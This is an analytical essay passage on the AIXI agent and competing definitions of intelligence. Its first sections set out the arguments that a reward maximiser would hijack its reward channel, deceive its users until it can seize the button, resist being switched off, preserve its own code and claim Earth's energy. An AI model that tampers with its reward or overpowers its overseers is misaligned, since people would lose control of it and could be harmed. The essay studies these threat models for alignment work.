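These recollections can't establish what Hutter said, and his agreement would not have been a proof anyway. In print, he had warned by 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, though he considered this a general problem with successful AI, not one specific to AIXI. In his book on the theory, he added that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would "probably resist this kind of manipulation", because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term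 survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

The comparison is weak because drugs damage the person who takes them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of later work by the AI researcher Michael Cohen and his colleagues, also compares such an agent to a heroin addict, but points out that a false reward signal need not impair its thinking. AIXI would still have to account for how people might react. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle and seizing the button yields 1, but with probability *s* people immediately switch AIXI off and it gets nothing more. AIXI then seizes the button if 1 − *s* is greater than 0.6, which means *s* is below 0.4. Hutter's prediction may be right for an AIXI that people can easily stop, but an AIXI that can prevent them from interfering has no such reason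 to leave the button alone.

Hutter's later papers are much closer to the view he reportedly denied holding. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) call reward hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". They write that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward, and that this follows "straightforwardly" from the instruction to maximise reward.

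### A picture taped over the camera

The word "straightforwardly" leaves out a lot, as a 2012 LessWrong discussion shows. One participant imagined an AIXI that gets more reward when its camera shows a happy puppy. In a laboratory, it would follow a puppy around. If it had a printer and some tape, it would print a picture of a happy one and tape it over the lens. If an asteroid threatened its computer, it would build a rocket to deflect the asteroid, then go back to looking at the picture. He suggested that it would treat a person who planned to unplug it the same way.

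Another participant answered, "This is not a proof." In terms of Turing machines, he wrote, AIXI has no option to change its input wires or the machine itself. A further objection was that an agent need not benefit from changing its goal. For example, a program searching for a proof of one theorem can't choose an easier theorem.

The objection about goals doesn't apply, because taping a picture over the lens changes AIXI's input and leaves its goal the same. The objection about wires is partly right, since AIXI's definition has no action that rewrites AIXI. But the definition does allow taping up the picture, because a camera with a picture over it is easy to describe as a computable environment in which one action changes what AIXI sees afterwards.

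The asteroid is harder to handle because it threatens the computer as well as the camera, and AIXI may not have learned that its rewards depend on the computer. Yudkowsky has argued both that AIXI would seize its reward channel and that it might drop an anvil on its own head. These claims are compatible, since AIXI can learn about covered cameras more easily than about damage to its own computer. But they mean a critic can't simply assume that AIXI would defend its computer from people.

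### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalized the idea of a covered camera mathematically. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 in every cycle.

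Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the reward it expects per cycle if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau make assumptions that favour honest work. If there is no box, they assume that trying to use one earns nothing and that honest work earns the maximum of 1. Using the box is then worth at least P, and honest work is worth at most

$$P\,\bar r+(1-P).$$

The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is a two-thirds probability that the box exists when honest work yields a reward of 0.5, and about 91 per cent when it yields 0.9.

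This responds to the complaint that AIXI can't change its wires, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to assign the box the high probability their argument requires. An AIXI with a dogma against touching the box might never explore that much. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise says that the arguments are incomplete as proofs and are not specific to AIXI.

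An agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, and so does one trying to predict its observations correctly. Of the four types Ring and Orseau study, only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box. This is because it gains by ruling out hypotheses, and it can't learn about the inner environment from the box's output.

In another version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action and receives no reward. They argue that the best reward-maximising agent then acts exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. This supports the claim that a reward maximiser would defend itself, but only for a variant of AIXI whose program is part of its environment, and it doesn't show that the agent would have to kill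 anyone.

### How the agent would find out

In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published an argument about how an advanced agent would learn that it can control its reward. Cohen and Hutter explained it for general readers in The Decoder. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. Its past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that it equals the number the camera records.

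The agent can test the hypothesis about the box by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis. From then on, it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends mainly on how long the agent has left to live. Suppose honest work pays 0.8 per cycle, n cycles remain, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a share *w* and the box hypothesis the rest. Putting up a paper with a 1 on it takes one cycle. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gets 1 in that cycle and every later one. If it's false, the agent loses one cycle's pay and returns to work. The test is worthwhile if

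$$w>\frac{0.8}{n-0.8\,(n-1)}.$$

A share of 0.4 per cent is enough with 1,000 cycles left, but the agent needs about 29 per cent with ten left and 80 per cent with one.

The danger to people comes from what the agent would do after the test. More energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans will damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none for humanity.

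Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Two of them hold for AIXI almost by definition. An advanced agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human, and AIXI considers every program as a hypothesis. The agent must also rationally weigh the benefits and drawbacks of learning, which AIXI does through its alternating sums and maxima.

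Two more conditions depend on AIXI's circumstances. First, the agent must not be strongly biased against the hypothesis that reward comes from a physical signal. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards probably would be, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than a description of the Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess. The bias also depends on the choice of universal machine. Second, the agent must lose little by running the test, which may not be true for an agent with a short life.

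The two remaining assumptions are more about the world than the agent. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. Neither follows from AIXI's formula. For example, an AIXI that can only output chess moves may have no way to reach the button.

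Designers can also deliberately break some of the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves, so the agent can't affect the outside world until it has received all of that episode's rewards. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that learns to expect high rewards and then avoids unfamiliar situations where it can't rule out low ones. It also sometimes lets a trusted mentor choose its actions.

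Others object that a trained system may never aim at reward. One critic described a monk who knows that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding but declines them because they would change what he pursues. This may be right about trained systems, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, whose formula ranks actions by expected reward alone.

### Stupidity or success

Bensinger is right that seizing the reward is no mistake by AIXI's own standards, as long as AIXI can take the button safely and keep it, because an agent that leaves the button alone and works honestly then earns less reward. Ring and Orseau write that, from its own perspective, the agent is "just doing its job". *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that most research on the subject treats exploiting the reward channel as optimal or dominant under the reward being optimised, and examines only whether agents find the exploit. On this view,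 missing the exploit would be more stupid than using it.

Even if an intelligent agent must understand what the reward was for, AIXI may meet that requirement. It might need to know exactly what its users want in order to keep them satisfied until it can take the button. The formula gives it reason to care about their wishes only as a means to reward.

Cohen and colleagues want an artificial general intelligence that can solve any solvable task and that people can steer towards a particular one. If AIXI seizes the button, that shows people can't reliably steer it with rewards. It isn't evidence that AIXI is bad at solving problems, and overcoming the people who guard the button would take considerable skill. Someone who still finds the behaviour stupid has a better case against the Legg–Hutter score than against AIXI, since the score counts observed reward and so gives an agent credit for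 seizing the button.

AIXI could still lose reward if it tried to take control of the reward button too early and people switched it off. To use this as evidence of stupidity, a critic would have to show that another agent with the same information would have waited.

| Condition | Clone game | Anvil | Reward button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the definition | Partly: in a single round, AIXI defects if it gives the mirror hypothesis too little weight | No: nobody has proved that AIXI would drop it | Partly: AIXI takes the button if it expects more reward that way, but killing its users requires further assumptions |
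| Failure means less reward | Yes | Yes, if death ends a stream of positive rewards | No: AIXI gains reward |
| A rival with equal resources does better | Yes, in a single round: two agents that recognise each other as copies get 3 each instead of 1 | Not shown | No: an honest rival earns less |
| Outlasts learning | Not shown: repeated play can teach cooperation | Not shown: AIXI may learn the danger from harmless damage | The behaviour can last, but it is not a failure to earn reward |
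| Does not single out one agent | Yes, if giving each contestant its own copy counts as the same test | Yes: an anvil can destroy any agent's computer | Yes: other reward maximisers have the same incentive |

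## Definitions of intelligence that count the cost

The clone game, the anvil and the reward button all test how much reward AIXI gets, not how much computing it uses. Someone who calls AIXI stupid may be objecting to the amount of computing, because trying every program is a wasteful way to find even a perfect answer. The Legg–Hutter score doesn't take computing into account. In October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a definition of intelligence that divides what an agent achieves by the resources it uses.

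### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky calls the achievement *optimisation power* and explains how to measure it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each up or down, which makes 1,024 settings, and only one setting opens it. Someone who wants the lock open and finds that setting has reached an outcome that only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes matches or beats. Because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, the outcome is worth 10 bits. If a second setting also opened the lock, the share would be 1 in 512 and the outcome would be worth 9 bits. In general,

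$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

The measure requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not a number for how good each one is. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, written two days later, Yudkowsky explains that he used a share of the possible outcomes instead of average utility so that agents with different goals could be compared. A score based on utilities doesn't allow this, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 5 would change its score without changing what it wants.

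The bits also measure how surprising a result would be if nothing had aimed at it. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that any behaviour optimises *some* set of preferences. Yudkowsky answered that it makes sense to call something an optimiser only when its supposed preferences help to predict what it will do. For example, supposing that a lottery wanted last week's numbers to win doesn't help to predict next week's.

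Legg raised a harder objection. When Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, described intelligence as hitting small targets in large spaces, Legg replied that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the ground slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. A commenter later gave an example with two tasks, each of which requires a file of ten million bits. In the first task, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two files qualify, all 0s or all 1s, and success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the file must play as a pleasant song. This is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve, but success is worth fewer bits because far more files qualify.

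Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at a glance. A searcher that could only submit files at random and be told "good" or "bad" would find it harder than the song. He takes random selection as his base case and treats human impressions of difficulty as something more complicated to be built on it. This is consistent, but the bits then measure how rare a result is, and a rare result may take very little thought.

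The figure also depends on how one counts outcomes. The lock has 1,024 settings if one counts switches, and vastly more if one counts the positions of its atoms. Real situations have no predefined list of outcomes, so someone has to choose how to weight them, much as the Legg–Hutter score requires choosing a universal machine.

### Powerful and stupid

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and never equated it with these bits. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* shows why he couldn't. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more power over the future than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

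"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. A bee can build hives but not dams, and a beaver can build dams but not hives, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" means that an agent counts as less intelligent if it needs more resources to get the same result. Yudkowsky lists time, processing, memory, and sensory and motor resources. He says that someone who loses her limbs becomes less powerful, but must be very intelligent if she can still achieve her goals without them. He first suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

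Natural selection is his main example of power without intelligence. It works across domains, since anything that affects the number of surviving offspring can become its material, and it has produced eyes, wings and brains. But it is extraordinarily slow. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) takes the standard formula from population genetics for how long a useful gene needs to reach every member of a population of size N:

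$$\text{generations}=\frac{2\ln N}{s}.$$

Here s is the gene's advantage. If its bearers have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, s is 0.03, and the gene takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At 25 years a generation, that is about 19,000 years. This assumes that the gene spreads at all, which has a probability of about 2s, or 6 per cent.

A gene is even less likely to spread if it depends on another gene that is still rare. Suppose a second gene gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also have the first. While 1 per cent of the population has the first gene, the second gives an average advantage of 0.05 per cent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. So the first gene has to become common before the second can start to spread, and a complex organ needs many such steps. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can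 design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, and can add one part because a later part will depend on it.

A commenter complained that these sums describe one gene at a time, which is like judging a brain by a single dendrite. Others have pointed out that natural selection has improved its own methods, for instance through sexual reproduction. Both points are reasonable and suggest that natural selection is more powerful than the arithmetic for one gene implies, but they don't alter Yudkowsky's overall comparison. He says natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, and thinks that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs.

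### AIXI's quotient

Exact AIXI needs unlimited computation, so the divisor grows without limit and the quotient is 0, whether AIXI achieves 10 bits or a million. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the power may have no limit either, and then the quotient has no definite value. One could even argue that AIXI, as a mathematical function, uses no resources, in which case the formula divides by zero.

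A stone achieves nothing and also gets 0, so the quotient doesn't distinguish it from AIXI. AIXI would get 0 whatever it did, which makes the quotient a poor way to learn anything about AIXI. The quotient also breaks one of Yudkowsky's own rules for a good definition, that an entity able to invent nanotechnology and enclose a star in solar collectors should count as highly intelligent. Yudkowsky and Muhia estimate that AIXI could do this.

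The argument against natural selection doesn't apply to AIXI either. Natural selection looks stupid because other agents would do much better with its resources. Another agent with unlimited computation can at best equal AIXI's Legg–Hutter score, provided that the score uses AIXI's prior. It might beat AIXI in a particular game, such as a single round against a copy, but no one has found a gap comparable to the one between natural selection and an engineer.

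Yudkowsky's complaint in June 2008 was that AIXI couldn't recognise itself, and he didn't mention its cost. The quotient would support a different charge.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson objected at once that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how much output a system gets from each combination of inputs. For a chess program, it would describe how well the program plays with a given amount of time and memory, and how much better it would play with a little more of either. Hanson warned that the hard part is grouping the tasks and inputs sensibly and deciding which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

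Yudkowsky largely conceded the objection to dividing bits by calculations. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he calls it "a very naive method". He compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Division gives both the same score, but the second is probably the better design, since 80-bit solutions are so much rarer than 40-bit ones.

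Random search shows the fault more clearly. Suppose someone draws outcomes at random from a very large set and keeps the best. A single draw scores 1.4 bits on average, and the best of 1,024 draws scores 10.8. Dividing by the number of draws therefore rates a person who guesses once more than 130 times as high as one who guesses 1,024 times, although both use the same mindless method.

But Yudkowsky did not think the production function solved his problem. Economists usually ask how much output rises with one more unit of input, which also involves dividing output by resources. They add up different inputs using market prices, which somebody has to set. If a mind would trade two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory might be twice as valuable, or the mind might be half as good at using its processor. An observer can't tell which without assuming the answer. Ideas also don't add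 up as goods do, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.

Yudkowsky fell back on a *partial ordering*, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of agents have no ranking, including AIXI and a human being, because AIXI would achieve more but also use more resources. AIXI is therefore neither more nor less intelligent than a person under this version of his proposal, which is the one he was prepared to defend.

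Hanson's approach is more informative because it keeps the whole curve. AIXI is the limit of such a curve as computing power grows, and AIXItl is a point along it that requires an absurd amount of computing power. Yudkowsky later moved in the same direction. *New report*, which announced his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, proposes formalising the return a mind gets from investing in more computing power or better algorithms.

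### Putting the cost into the goal

Another reply to Yudkowsky was that the definition doesn't need the word "efficient". If speed or economy matters, it can be part of the goal, and slow or wasteful agents will then fail to achieve that goal. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a similar argument that the bits of optimisation already reflect the resources used, because a machine that calculates forever without acting achieves nothing.

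This works for machines inside the world. In a chess game with a clock, for example, a computer running AIXItl would run out of time before making its first move. It doesn't work for AIXI, which does all its computation between cycles, while its environment waits. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, noted that when nobody counts trials, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

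Another objection is that dividing ability by resources conflicts with ordinary speech, which Legg and Hutter's example of the rat also appealed to. Suppose a supercomputer reasons like a nine-year-old, and a telephone with a thousandth of its resources reasons like an eight-year-old. People would call the supercomputer smarter, but division would give the telephone a score nearly a thousand times higher. Intelligence tests follow ordinary speech here. Although they limit time and forbid calculators, they don't lower scores for larger brains.

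Yudkowsky answers that people who want to talk about raw impact can use the term "optimisation power", leaving "intelligence" to mean how well an agent uses its resources. This is a reasonable definition for a technical term, but it doesn't match how people ordinarily use the word. Speed alone doesn't capture ordinary usage either. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested measuring bits per second, then observed that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

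### Wang: intelligence as a response to scarcity

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must have finite processing capacity and work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and may need answers before it has finished processing them. It must also be open to experience of any content, including experience that contradicts its beliefs.

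AIXI meets the knowledge condition in Wang's definition, because it starts out ignorant and its hypotheses cover every computable environment. It fails the resource condition, because it never has to decide what to leave out. The definition therefore excludes AIXI from the class of intelligent systems rather than rating it as a less intelligent one. AIXItl is finite, but its environment has to wait while it runs every surviving candidate program, so it isn't a real-time system either.

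Wang's definition has an awkward consequence. If a woman's memory and speed of thought grew without limit and her answers only got better, she would stop counting as intelligent once she had all the resources she needed. Wang can reply that this never happens to anything physical, so the definition is no less useful as a guide to building machines. But AIXI is an imaginary agent with unlimited resources, and the definition excludes it by stipulation.

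### Chollet: the price of a skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, counts a different cost in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. His measure asks how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, it is

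$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{D_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\Big].$$

T is a task from a chosen range, θ is the level of skill required, and ω is a weight for how much that skill matters. C is a curriculum, a course of experience that brings the system to the required level, and p is its probability. In the fraction, which is the main part of the formula, D is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the final task goes beyond what the training examples already reveal. P is the share of the solution built into the system, and E is the relevant new information the system received while learning.

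Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 100 bits to describe, and D is 0.4. A system that starts with 10 of those bits and receives 30 bits of relevant information scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), which is 1. A system that starts with 50 bits and also receives 30 scores 0.4/(0.5 + 0.3), or one half, even if it ends up equally skilled. A system that starts with 10 bits and needs 70 bits of information also scores one half.

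Chollet's formula doesn't include computation, so AIXI should do well. He mentions computing, time, energy and risk as factors one might add, but he leaves them out. Strictly speaking, the formula applies to systems that produce a program for each task, which AIXI doesn't do. But AIXI fits the spirit of the formula, because it begins with almost no knowledge of any particular task and learns a great deal from what it observes. The formula would also penalize choosing a universal machine to make one solution short, since that choice builds in knowledge beforehand. The score would still depend partly on the choice of machine, because Chollet also measures information by program length.

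### Newer proposals

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) scores the intelligence of an algorithm and its hardware together, then divides the electrical power the hardware draws by that score. A machine that draws 500 watts and scores 0.5 needs 1,000 watts per unit of intelligence, and lower figures are better. The framework builds on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. If AIXItl ran 2<sup>100</sup> candidate programs and erased one bit for each, a single cycle would take at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

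*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence by the range and level of abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics. Speed is one of the ten, so a system can lose at most a tenth of the total score for being slow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps the Legg–Hutter score and deducts nothing for the computing resources a system uses.

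| Definition | What counts against an agent | AIXI | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Lost reward only | Highest, with its own prior | Has a score, but nobody has proved that it is high |
| Power divided by resources | All resources together | Zero or undefined | Above zero, but tiny |
| Yudkowsky's partial ordering | Doing worse with the same resources | No ranking against any finite agent | Below any program that does as well with less |
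| Hanson's production function | Each input separately | The limit of the curve | A point that needs enormous computing power |
| Wang | Having enough resources, or being unable to work in real time | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Chollet | Built-in knowledge and experience | High, if the formula applies | Unknown |
| *Watts-Per-Intelligence* | Electrical power | No value | Very poor |
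| Hendrycks and colleagues | Slowness, for a tenth of the marks | No value for speed | Fails on speed |

### Computation and experience

AIXI does badly under a definition of intelligence that counts how much computation an agent uses, but well under one that counts how much experience it needs. Yudkowsky lists both processing and sensory input as resources, but an agent can use less of one by using more of the other.

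Suppose a sequence comes from one of the roughly one million programs that are 20 bits long. A learner could go through a list of these programs, using each one to predict until it makes a mistake. The learner would run only one program for each prediction, but in the worst case it would make about a million mistakes. Solomonoff's predictor, which runs all the programs, makes at most 20. With 100-bit programs, the limits are about 10<sup>30</sup> mistakes for the learner and 100 for Solomonoff's predictor.

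No other learner can do much better than this across all sources. If a source prints 20 random bits and then only zeros, any learner gets about ten of the first 20 wrong on average, because the bits it has seen don't help it predict the next one. Solomonoff's predictor may make more mistakes than that, but at most ten more, plus a few for the extra bits needed to describe such a source. Yudkowsky himself says it predicts sequences with "(vastly) superintelligent acuity".

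Unlike AIXI, natural selection calculates nothing and tries everything out on living creatures. If half of a population of 100,000 carried the gene with the 3 per cent advantage, a statistician who counted everyone's children could detect the difference after one generation, assuming that family sizes vary about as much as expected by chance. Natural selection cannot detect and act on this difference, so the gene has to spread through its carriers having more children. This waste of experience, which AIXI avoids, is a large part of what people mean when they call natural selection stupid.

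A critic can answer that AIXI's internal computation is also a blind search. A good engineer rejects whole families of bad designs without examining each one, while AIXI's formula includes every program, however hopeless. This is true, but the objection applies only to AIXI's computation.

The bound limits only how many wrong predictions AIXI makes, and a single one can be fatal to an agent. It also doesn't cover actions that AIXI never tries, so it doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior.

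AIXItl needs an enormous amount of computation, and Hutter's optimality theorem doesn't limit how many mistakes it makes before it learns. Nobody has shown that it can learn from little experience.

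## Whether AIXI is a mind or an optimiser

Yudkowsky's map shows all minds within a larger space of optimisation processes, and he suggested that AIXI might be an optimiser but not a mind. Whether he was right depends on what "mind" and "optimiser" mean, and people disagree about both. According to *Defining optimization*, researchers who study the foundations of agency have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and tend to feel that they "know it when they see it".

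### Searching and steering

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power by how small a target a process hits. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that this measure covers two very different activities.

A selection process evaluates options and outputs the best one. It can evaluate any option at any time, evaluating one doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by what its sensors detect and can't go back to try another path.

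A chess program does both selection and control. It is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by selection, searching through continuations that it can discard without affecting the game. AIXI likewise compares every plan while the environment is paused, then performs an action that it can't take back.

Demski also describes an extreme kind of selection, in which evaluating an option takes so little computation that a process can check them all and output the best. AIXI's formula does this. A search with limited resources has to choose carefully what to evaluate next, because every evaluation uses processing power. Demski regards this as a control problem inside the search, which AIXI doesn't face because it evaluates every option.

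Demski judges a selector by how good its choice is according to its own model, and a controller by what happens in the world. In the toy world with two buttons, a plan consists of a first press and a second press for each of the two rewards that could follow it, so AIXI has eight plans. Only one plan has the top expected reward of 19/11, so AIXI achieves 3 bits as a selector. Its result as a controller depends on which program is the true environment.

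| True environment | AIXI's reward | Plans that do at least as well | Bits as a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 4 of 8 | 1 |

The dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter constructed can make this gap much larger. If the dogma is "do nothing", AIXI always picks the best plan according to its model but may achieve nothing in the world. AIXI is a perfect selector by definition, but how good a controller it is depends on its prior and its environment.

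Demski was responding to a paper that defined an optimiser more narrowly, as something that searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A machine that evaluated AIXI's formula would meet this definition, but one that looked up the same actions in a finite table wouldn't, although the two count as the same agent under the Legg–Hutter score.

### An equation and a machine

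Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, looks at how a whole physical system behaves and ignores its internal workings. He calls a system optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so despite disturbances.

One of his examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the right answer. A tree also qualifies, since it keeps growing after losing a branch. Bouncing billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but can't bring back a drop that has escaped.

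AIXI is an equation, so it has no physical states and can't be an optimising system in Flint's sense. He treats even a computer that runs an optimisation algorithm as a collection of atoms, so that we always study an optimiser together with what it changes.

A machine that approximates AIXI could qualify as an optimiser. When MC-AIXI plays its version of Pac-Man, the system is the computer that runs both the player and the game. If someone moved Pac-Man to another corner, a well-trained player would probably recover and go on to a high score, but it might not recover if someone changed a few bits of its program.

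Flint calls a system dualistic if one can separate the part that optimises from the part it optimises. A robot moving a vase is dualistic, and it can cope with someone shifting the vase but perhaps not with a cut wire. A tree, which isn't dualistic, can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. AIXI's Cartesian boundary takes this dualism to its limit, because the formula allows for any computable disturbance to the environment but none to the calculation, which is what the anvil disturbs.

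A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition leaves out learning. The reviewer thought an agent must be able to steer a class of universes without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Otherwise, the risk from optimisers would include pandemics, since bacteria "optimise" for infection. AIXI has this ability, since it considers every computable environment. It lacks the physical existence that Flint requires, though a working approximation of AIXI could have both.

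Flint warns that the question "Is X an optimiser?" doesn't always have an answer. A person trying to get rich needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimising for money. For a machine based on AIXI, the better question is whether the machine and its surroundings together reliably reach the same few results.

### The intelligence of a toaster

Legg and Hutter said they didn't care whether an agent's internal workings were intelligent. The standard objection is Block's example of a machine that looks up every reply in a table.

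In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, rather than a quality some people have more of than others. He imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. For each later reply, it searches for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, so its replies are always sensible.

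Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of it. Block accepts a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If it is, sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and the process that produces the behaviour also matters.

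For any fixed lifetime, there is a finite table of AIXI's actions. On Block's view, a machine that looks up its actions in this table is no more intelligent than his talking machine. But a machine that could evaluate AIXI's formula might still be intelligent, even though the two machines would behave identically.

Block gives some support to this distinction. He says that a machine with general principles of learning and problem-solving could have intelligence of its own, even if people built it. AIXI learns by Bayes's rule and solves problems by maximising expected reward, and nobody thought of its answers beforehand.

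But Block also says that a lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, without programmers. His objection is that its processing is too elementary. AIXI's processing is also elementary in a way, since it applies one rule to an endless list of programs. Block says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, but he admits he can't say exactly what that is.

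AIXI is a less clear case than the table because it learns. Reading one entry in the table makes no use of the others, but when AIXI evaluates its formula, a single short program consistent with the evidence can guide its predictions in many situations it has never met.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses may also simulate thinking people, such as a chess opponent, but this wouldn't necessarily mean that AIXI was thinking. Block argues, more tentatively, that a computer could work out what someone would say from a description of their mind without having any of that person's thoughts.

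Block also considers an amended definition, under which intelligence means responding sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. AIXI doesn't meet this definition, because the number of futures in its formula grows exponentially with the number of cycles. With two actions and two possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of futures by four, so ten cycles produce about a million futures and twenty about a trillion.

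Block answers that anyone who accepts this amendment has conceded that the internal process matters. He adds that human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, in which case people might fail the test too. The amendment also reopens the dispute over whether intelligence requires efficiency.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the talking machine's use of language, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If behaviour alone determines intelligence, AIXI and a table of its actions must be equally intelligent.

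### A quarrel about a simple optimiser

In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that intelligence was simple and cited AIXI as evidence. A sceptic objected that reducing every state of the world to a single number, the reward, didn't look simple. The first participant replied that AIXI doesn't do this, because the reward arrives as part of the percept and AIXI learns how the environment produces it. The sceptic asked what supplies the reward, and the first participant said a human operator does. The sceptic replied that this leaves the hard parts to somebody else without solving them.

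The defender then accused the sceptic of being ready to change the meaning of "simple" as soon as anyone explained how AIXI worked. The sceptic denied this and wrote that algorithms that optimise across many domains can be simple, but then "they can hardly be described as intelligent". Another participant pointed out that giant lookup tables are simple too, and that most people think they aren't intelligent.

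The accusation was partly unfair, because people can reject a definition for including something that plainly doesn't belong without redefining the word. Block gives the example of an imaginary definition of life that turns out to include paper clips, which anyone can reject without having a better definition.

But it is less obvious that AIXI is unintelligent than that a paper clip is lifeless, so the sceptic needed a further argument. AIXI's simplicity isn't enough, because although its formula fits on one line, the programs consistent with the evidence may be as complicated as the world they predict. The sceptic could have argued, as Block might, that the procedure is too elementary, but would then have needed to explain what richer procedure intelligence requires.

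### Predicting AIXI from its goals

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs.

Daniel Dennett compares three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts. We can assume it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring. Or we can take what he calls the *intentional stance*: treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. The intentional stance works for people and chess computers, and even slightly for thermostats.

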